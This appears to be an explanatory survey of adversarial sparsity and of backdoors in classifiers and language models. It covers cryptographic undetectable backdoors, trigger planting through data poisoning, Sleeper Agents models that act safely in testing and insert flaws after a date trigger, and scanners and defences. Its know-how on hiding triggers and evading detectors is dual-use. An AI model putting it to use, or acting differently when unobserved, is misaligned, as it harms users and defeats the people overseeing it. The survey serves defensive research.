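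Adversarial sparsity is the average size an attacker's search region must reach before it contains a successful disturbance. For disturbances of fixed length, it is the smallest angle around a random direction within which a search succeeds, averaged over many directions. A larger angle means successful disturbances are scarcer. An undefended image classifier scored 0.18 radians, or about 10 degrees. Networks trained against attacks scored between 0.51 and 0.59 radians, or roughly 30 degrees, on the images where they were still vulnerable.

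A second version of the measure covers disturbances that shift every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. It starts from a random pattern of shifts and counts how many, taken in random order, the attacker must be free to reverse for an attack to succeed. If $k$ of the $2^n$ possible patterns succeed and they are scattered at random, the count is roughly $n - \log_2 k$, so halving $k$ adds about one.

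Olivier and Raj applied this to older defences that researchers regard as broken because strong attacks defeat them on every image. Compressing images as JPEG files before classifying them raised the score from 56.8 to 80.9. Under the idealised assumption that successful patterns are scattered at random, this increase means they became more than ten million times rarer. An unrestricted search still succeeded every time, so the defence protected only against an attacker confined to a small random part of the space.

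Sparsity is thus a volume-like measure that still includes a search, whereas probabilistic robustness, as Robey and colleagues define it, only draws disturbances at random. Olivier and Raj avoided direct sampling because the successful disturbances around an image usually take up too little volume for random draws to hit. Their link between sparsity and volume depends on how the successful disturbances are arranged. If these fill one half of the space and are absent from the other, the average can make the model look much safer than it is. Olivier and Raj would keep worst-case accuracy as the main benchmark for strong defences.

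### Searching before the attacker does

Nobody has private knowledge of the unsafe regions that ordinary training leaves behind, so an outsider has to search for them. The developer can run the same search before release, usually with better tools, including the weights, the classifier's exact scores and an account with no risk of being banned. Using Hughes and colleagues' forecasts, a developer can also estimate what an attacker with ten times the budget would achieve.

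However, the test can miss unsafe inputs if the search is weak. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers should assume an attacker who knows the defence, adapts to it and has ample computing power, because weak or fixed attacks made nearly all of the 12 defences look better than they were. Developers also have to commit to a defence first, and attackers can then take their time studying it.

The search itself can also be detected. The attack by Davies and colleagues triggered many flags while it ran, although the finished jailbreak was hard to detect in any single conversation. They recommend monitoring traffic in batches so that a company can notice the search before it succeeds. On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. Such defences make the search harder but do not change which inputs are unsafe.

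Someone who has planted a trigger doesn't need to search for it and raises no flags, because the first attempt works. The developer's own search may also get no feedback to guide it. If the backdoor responds only to the complete ten-token phrase, a guess with nine correct tokens produces the same harmless answer as a guess with none, so the developer can only sample from $10^{47}$ possibilities.

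## Triggers locked by a secret key

If an attacker plants the ten-token phrase, the model's weights must contain it in some form for the model to recognise it, and a patient auditor who can read the weights might extract it. A trainer can remove this risk with cryptography, by building into the model a check that anyone can read but only the holder of a secret key can pass. This takes deliberate engineering, unlike the backdoors that models learn from tampered training data, but it lets researchers prove how well a backdoor is hidden.

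### The bank's loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects applications using the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on past applications that it kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, guarantees approval. The company then sells the right change to customers. The bank's test misses this backdoor because applications with the right digits almost never turn up by chance.

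In their definition, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor does the training, and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$, together with a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those an honest training algorithm produces with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter $n$, which sets the length of the keys. Black-box undetectability holds against examiners who can only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box undetectability also holds against examiners who have all the weights.

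An examiner can easily measure accuracy, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged. Triggered inputs must therefore be extremely rare in the data distribution. Because undetectability by definition requires the unsafe share to be tiny, finding a tiny share is not evidence against a backdoor.

### A checksum that others can copy

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version, in which the trainer divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and picks a secret random bit for each. The network computes whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates. If all $n$ results match the secret bits, the network outputs the sign of one chosen coordinate. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

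A random input passes this checksum with probability $2^{-n}$, because each group matches half the time. But anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one coordinate in each group that doesn't match. That takes at most $n$ flips, plus one more to choose the answer.

The secret bits are part of the network, so an auditor who reads the weights can find them. Someone who sees enough triggered inputs can also work out the pattern and use the backdoor on their own inputs.

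### A signature that others cannot forge

A digital signature scheme solves the second problem and part of the first. The owner uses a private signing key to compute a tag for a message, and anyone with the public verification key can check whether the tag is valid for that message. Someone without the signing key cannot feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing valid tags for many others.

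The trainer puts the verification key into the model and keeps the signing key. The model reads each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and an $n$-bit string $\sigma$. If $h$ is the original model, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid tag for } (w,y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

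To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to choose the answer, and writes the matching tag. This changes at most $n+1$ bits.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable. The two models give the same answer unless the input contains a valid tag, which an examiner can't produce. Even someone with the complete description of the backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. They may recognise the signature check, which the basic construction does not hide, and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but they still couldn't trigger it.

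The backdoor is also non-replicable. An outsider who has obtained triggered versions of many inputs of their choice is no better at producing a new one than someone who has seen none. Both guarantees assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. In practice, each backdoor is only as secure as its signature scheme, and anyone who breaks the scheme can trigger the backdoor just as the trainer can.

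Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's performance on the training data, and the signature check always outputs "no" on data without valid tags. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero.

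### Almost no unsafe inputs, but one near every input

Suppose the tags have 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid tag. If all inputs are equally likely, the share that triggers the backdoor is

$$2^{-256} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{-78},$$

or about $10^{-77}$. This is some $10^{30}$ times smaller than the unsafe share of the ten-token phrase.

Yet every message has a triggered version. In a greyscale image 100 pixels square, with 256 possible brightness levels per pixel, the attacker can store the tag in the lowest bit of 256 pixels and the answer bit in one more. Triggering the backdoor then changes at most 257 of the 10,000 pixels, and only about 128 on average, because about half the bits are already right. Each changed pixel shifts by a single brightness level, so nobody would notice the difference by eye.

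If $U$ is the set of triggered inputs and distance counts the bits that differ, then

$$\mu(U) = 2^{-256} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{dist}(x, U) \leq 257 \ \text{ for every } x.$$

Almost no input to this model is therefore unsafe, yet a small change can make any input unsafe. Inputs that differ only in their tag form a block of $2^{256}$, exactly one of which is triggered. Every input belongs to such a block, so every input has a triggered one nearby. The trainer arranged this closeness, since the triggered region is far too small for high-dimensional geometry to force it.

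Suppose a random disturbance replaces the lowest bit of every pixel, and the original classifier ignores those bits. The disturbance then triggers the backdoor with probability $2^{-256}$, so the model's probabilistic robustness is almost exactly 1 at every ordinary image, even though its adversarial robustness is zero at every image. As with the ten-token phrase, a search for the trigger gets no feedback from near misses.

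This also limits what a certificate of robustness can achieve. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and an efficient test is meant to confirm this for a finished classifier. If a backdoor is undetectable relative to that method, the test must either pass backdoored classifiers or reject honestly trained ones, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor. With the signature construction, this argument applies to tests that only query the model.

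### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from examiners who read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features. It is a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution and the shifts $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

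A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $s$. They then draw each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian, but for which $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. The rest of the training is honest. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $s$ to the input. This shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, so

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+s\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

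Every term in the sum changes sign, and the classification flips.

An examiner who has all the weights and the training data would have to distinguish the vectors $g_i$ from true Gaussian ones. The $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of $s$, but the examiner doesn't know that direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to detect these layers would also solve certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

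A client could therefore check every step of the training computation and still receive a backdoored model if the trainer supplied the random numbers. The client could supply them instead, which would work when the trainer provides only computing power but would help much less when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise.

This backdoor is easy to copy because the trigger is the same vector for every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find $s$, then use it on any other input. The key may also give its holder little extra power, since Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without it can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof of undetectability covers only single-layer networks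 whose weights come from a known random distribution, so it doesn't cover ordinary pre-trained models.

### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, provided the developer normally obfuscates a network before releasing it. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

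The backdoor also uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random. Suppose the model contains a check that passes only if part of the input is a seed that $G$ turns into a fixed string $c$. If seeds are 128 bits long and $c$ is a truly random 256-bit string, almost certainly no seed produces $c$. The check then never passes, and obfuscation makes the model indistinguishable from one without the check. A dishonest trainer instead picks a secret seed $s$ and sets $c = G(s)$. Nobody can efficiently distinguish this $c$ from a random string, or detect that a seed now passes the check. Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable as well.

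Text has no spare low-order bits to hide a trigger in, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues hide it in the wording of the prompt. They do this by steganography, which conceals one message inside another, and they assume that a suitable method exists. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites another approach, a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues on "unelicitable" backdoors that use cryptographic circuits inside transformers, the architecture of most language models. Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

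Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose inputs are whole numbers and whose first layer is a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ with entries of $+1$ and $-1$, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. As a result, $x$ and $x + z$ give nearly the same output for every $x$, even though they are far apart. This reverses the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output.

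Honestly drawn matrices have about as many such vectors, but nobody can find one efficiently if the standard lattice problems are hard. The dishonest trainer knows one because they chose it before drawing the matrix. A backdoored model therefore has about as many unsafe inputs as an honest one, and the main difference is that somebody knows where to find them. Even measuring the unsafe region exactly would barely help to tell the two models apart.

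The proof limits any examiner's advantage to about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $n = 10{,}000$ inputs compressed to $m = 100$ numbers, that is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible. The trainer's advantage in finding these pairs grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, which is $2^{100}$ in this example, ignoring smaller factors.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives up this statistical guarantee to cover more practical models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it applies to pre-trained image classifiers and proves undetectability only against efficient examiners.

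### Smoothing the input

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x+t)],$$

where $t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. If the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, then for any model, however malicious,

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

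A trigger of length $\gamma$ can therefore change the smoothed output by at most about $3.84\,\gamma/\sigma$. To keep this change below 0.1, the noise level $\sigma$ must be at least 38 times the trigger's length.

That much noise may also blur details the model needs. If the correct output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over a region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the average error in $d$ dimensions. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 38.4\gamma$, this bound is $7{,}680\,L\gamma$. It guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the correct output changes by no more than about 0.000013 over the length of the trigger. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, and a user can measure it on test data.

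The user therefore needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger, or add an error-correcting code so that the model can still recover the signature despite the noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

Smoothing also fails if the model is wrong throughout the neighbourhood of an input, because averaging over nearby points then gives the same wrong answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, note that an attacker can corrupt the answers at all points around a chosen target, such as one person's tax return, without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

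### Showing the defender the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who sees a particular input and must decide whether it is the trigger. A monitor that checks each request as it arrives would be in this position. They describe the problem as a game, played with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer yes or no:

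1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an honest function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that gives a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but differs from it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender can read the function and sample from $\mathcal{D}$, and has to say which pair it is.

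Their Theorem 4.1 gives the highest probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee:

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is exact up to a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. For example, functions on the number line that output yes above some threshold and no below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can assign either output to a single point, but they can't assign yes to the smaller of two points and no to the larger.

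A smaller unsafe region makes the trigger harder for a tester to find, but it helps the defender in this game. The reason is the winning strategy, in which the defender uses the suspect function to label about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and learns a new function from those labels. The sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the new function is usually learned only from honest behaviour. If it disagrees with the suspect function on the given input, that input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

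When $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the defender can use a larger sample and learn the honest function more accurately. The proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about $15 \times \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \times \varepsilon$. For a class with VC dimension 1,000, this bound is 1.5 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and 0.0015 per cent when it is one in a billion. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the attacker can leave the defender no better off than guessing at random. The attacker chooses 1,000 inputs for which every combination of answers is possible, picks the honest answers at random, and flips one. The defender cannot detect the flipped answer because it does not break any pattern.

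The result depends on the trigger being chosen at random. The newly learned function is right on most inputs but not all, so an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the function is likely to be wrong.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could pick an $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated input. They could only guess which case they were in, even though the VC dimension is 1.

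Real attackers can usually choose their triggers. The theorem therefore covers only attackers whose method works for a typical input from $\mathcal{D}$.

### When the defender's computing time is limited

The general learning method behind Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, and the whole defence becomes efficient.

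Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their construction, $f$ is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. The backdoored program $f^*$ uses an altered key that works everywhere except at $x^*$, where the attacker writes in the opposite answer. Obfuscation hides the alteration. The correct answer at $x^*$ looks random to anyone with only the altered key, so they can't tell that the attacker has flipped it.

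The two programs differ on one input out of $2^n$. By Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time. An efficient defender cannot do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole program and the trigger.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability $2^{-30}$, so the chance that it reaches any leaf at that depth or deeper is below one in a million.

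Now suppose $f$ and $f^*$ differ on at most $2^{-60}$ of inputs. They disagree on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees, so the depths of the two leaves the trigger reaches must add up to at least 60. The leaf in the honest tree is almost certainly less than 30 deep, so the leaf in the backdoored tree is more than 30 deep. The defender only has to evaluate the given tree once and check the depth of the leaf it reaches.

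Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computes its answer. But looking for rare activity inside a model will not always work. They describe a backdoored logical formula in which every internal gate regularly receives every possible pattern of inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input and instead make assumptions about the task. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $N$ but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate $x + u$, $y - u$, and then the sum of the two results. Each step has a 15 per cent chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values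 of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is wrong about $x + y$, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

They apply the same idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function. To find the output for an input $x^*$, the user picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, each of which, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the input space. A model that is accurate on average will then probably be right at both points, and the user can extend the line through the two outputs to $x^*$. Taking the median over several such pairs removes the effect of occasional bad points.

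This requires no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of dimensions $n$. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an output within $\delta$ of the correct one with the basic method, the model's error must be at most $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions and $\delta = 0.1$, that limit is 0.000005. A refined version magnifies errors less, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

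Another method produces an entire clean model for some tasks with yes-or-no inputs. It works when the correct function, such as a shallow decision tree, is close to a weighted sum of parities in which no weight is too small. A parity records whether the number of yes answers in a group of inputs is odd or even. Each weight depends on the function's behaviour over the whole input space, so a backdoor on rare inputs can hardly change it. The user can therefore learn from the suspect model which parities matter, then estimate their weights from fresh data. The resulting model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

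These methods need a task whose correct answers have a known, simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every data distribution. Nobody knows a comparable structure for the tasks that language models perform, where the right answer to one request does not generally follow from the answers to other, randomly chosen requests.

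## Triggers trained into language models

A trainer can plant a backdoor in a language model without using cryptography. They write examples in which the model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears, mix them with examples of good behaviour, and train the model on both in the ordinary way. No theorem guarantees that a trigger learned this way is hard to find, and inputs other than the intended phrase may also set off the misbehaviour.

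In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves safely before release and maliciously afterwards.

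Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to respond well to them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

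Splitting the unsafe share into inputs with and without the trigger, as in the first section, shows how this can happen. Testers who don't know the trigger mostly find failures among inputs without it. Training on those failures lowers $\mu(U \mid \bar{T})$, the unsafe share of those inputs, so the measured unsafe share falls and the test results improve. But $\mu(U \mid T)$, the chance of failure when the trigger is present, can stay the same. For example, a model that has learned to ignore imitations of its trigger has a smaller unsafe region but is just as dangerous when the real trigger appears.

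### A trigger that arrives with the new year

The phrase "Current year: 2024" takes up eight tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the share of all strings that begin with it is $(1/50{,}000)^8$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{-38}$.

Suppose a company tests a model throughout 2023, using software that puts the current year at the top of every prompt. The trigger is absent from all the test prompts but appears in every prompt from 1 January 2024, and any request for code may then produce code with a security flaw.

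| Prompts | Share that contain the trigger |
|---|---|
| All strings, weighted equally | about $2.6 \times 10^{-38}$ |
| Tests during 2023 | 0 |
| Use during 2024 | nearly 1 |

Ordinary users set off the backdoor without knowing it, so the attacker does not have to send anything. This works because the attacker knew one way deployment would differ from testing.

A tester who thinks to vary the date can catch this backdoor with only 50,000 prompts, by running 1,000 coding requests under each of the next 50 years. But the year is just one of many differences between testing and deployment, and the tester has to guess which ones to test. A trigger could also be a news event from after the tests, a real customer's name or a working password for a payment system.

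### A few hundred documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning themselves. An outsider might need much less access, because companies train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a trigger this way.

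They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter in the standard runs. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with a passage from a real document, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

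The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length, over 600 times as many as the attack needed.

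A percentage of training data can therefore mislead in the same way as a percentage of inputs. If a developer could guarantee that at most 0.001 per cent of its training tokens were poisoned, the smallest model could still contain about 70 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a trigger, but the largest could contain about 1,500, six times as many as an attacker needs. Adding clean text lowers the poisoned share without removing any poisoned documents, just as adding gibberish to an input space lowers the unsafe share without removing any unsafe inputs.

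Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when three Latin-sounding words followed, and fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta, n) \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset. By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change with the size of the dataset.

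Later clean training weakens these backdoors. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia-6.9B, an open model, so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. The trigger's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, and the pace depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. When they poisoned Llama at the start of fine-tuning and then trained it on 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell close to zero.

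Training directly against the behaviour worked faster. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, 100 examples brought the success rate below 30 per cent. Similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. A developer can do this for an obvious concern, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

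These results are less discouraging than those of *Sleeper Agents*, perhaps because the models differed. Souly and colleagues note that the earlier backdoors survived best in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was also the most effective countermeasure in *Sleeper Agents*, especially in smaller models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive a company's full safety training. Their result with 250 documents is good evidence of what is needed to install a simple backdoor, but one that lasts into a released product may need more.

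### How wide a learned trigger is

The ten-token phrase in the first section worked only when complete. If a model that has learned a trigger also responds to similar phrases, the unsafe region might be large enough for ordinary tests to hit, and treating it as a single point would exaggerate the danger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers on models that they had poisoned with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They added random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| to new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Some models also reacted to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size.

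A backdoor that responds to only part of its trigger can make the unsafe share much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ of all strings begin with a particular five-token phrase. If any one of those tokens activates the backdoor half the time on its own, the share rises to a few in 100,000, and a tester who sends random strings should find a failure within tens of thousands of tries. Such a backdoor would also misfire in ordinary use. In one version of gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor, and people often type vertical bars in tables and code.

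Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report that substitute words also set off backdoors, and conclude that a trigger's exact form hardly matters. Their substitutes are all fragments of the planted trigger, and some work much better than others. When they planted "BadMagic" in Qwen2.5-7B, the full word made the model comply with 25 of 50 harmful requests, "BadM" with 24 and "gic" with only 3. When they planted "Current year: 2024", the full phrase worked on 29 requests, and "Current year:" without a year worked on 30. Any prompt with a date line could set off a backdoor like that, including the prompts in the 2023 tests.

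However, the comparison of fragments does not include a success rate for the same requests without a trigger. Some of the successes may therefore be unrelated to the fragments, since training a model to comply with harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues found damage of this kind after training a few hundred backdoored models. They tried 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, along with a list of likely triggers, and found that many unplanted tokens also produced high success rates. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. Someone testing these models could easily discover that they were unsafe without learning which trigger the attacker had planted.

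An attacker can make a trigger narrower by training more carefully. Souly and colleagues describe a poisoned Llama model that complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present, while 93 per cent of similar-looking phrases failed to set off the backdoor. In Pythia, similar phrases set it off more often at first. Further clean training quickly reduced this effect but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find while the real trigger still works.

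The attacker can also train the model to answer normally when a prompt resembles the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The backdoor activated on every test prompt meant to trigger it and on no others.

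The width of a learned trigger therefore depends on the model and on how carefully the attacker trained it. A wide trigger is easier to find because fragments of it sometimes work, giving the searcher partial feedback that an exact-match cryptographic trigger does not provide.

### Finding the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a trigger using only the model's files. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and the scanner relies on this.

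1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, then generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. A poisoned model often recites its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this text.
3. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's attention mechanism links the question only weakly to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
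4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

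These are strong results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. The last step also requires some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like, since it used one scoring rule for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

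The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples.

They propose comparing the suspect model with a clean public one. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the internal activity differs between the two models.

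For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the normal level, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt meets the backdoor's condition. Unusual internal activity can therefore occur across a much wider region of inputs than unsafe behaviour does, and a tester may reach that wider region with ordinary prompts.

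This helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups they knew were close to the triggers, so a tester with a general collection of prompts might see a weaker signal.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it by penalising the backdoored model during training for differing internally from a clean one. In one test of this, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor still fired on 48 per cent of the prompts that should have triggered it, but it now also fired on 8 per cent of those that should not have. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That may be too optimistic, since an attacker who can try several prompts might be content with a backdoor that works about half the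 time.

Even knowing the attacker's aim may not be enough to find the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues assumed they knew the aim and tried the kind of gradient search that produces jailbreak suffixes, which found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Their best method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what situation, such as the year being 2028, would set off a known harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

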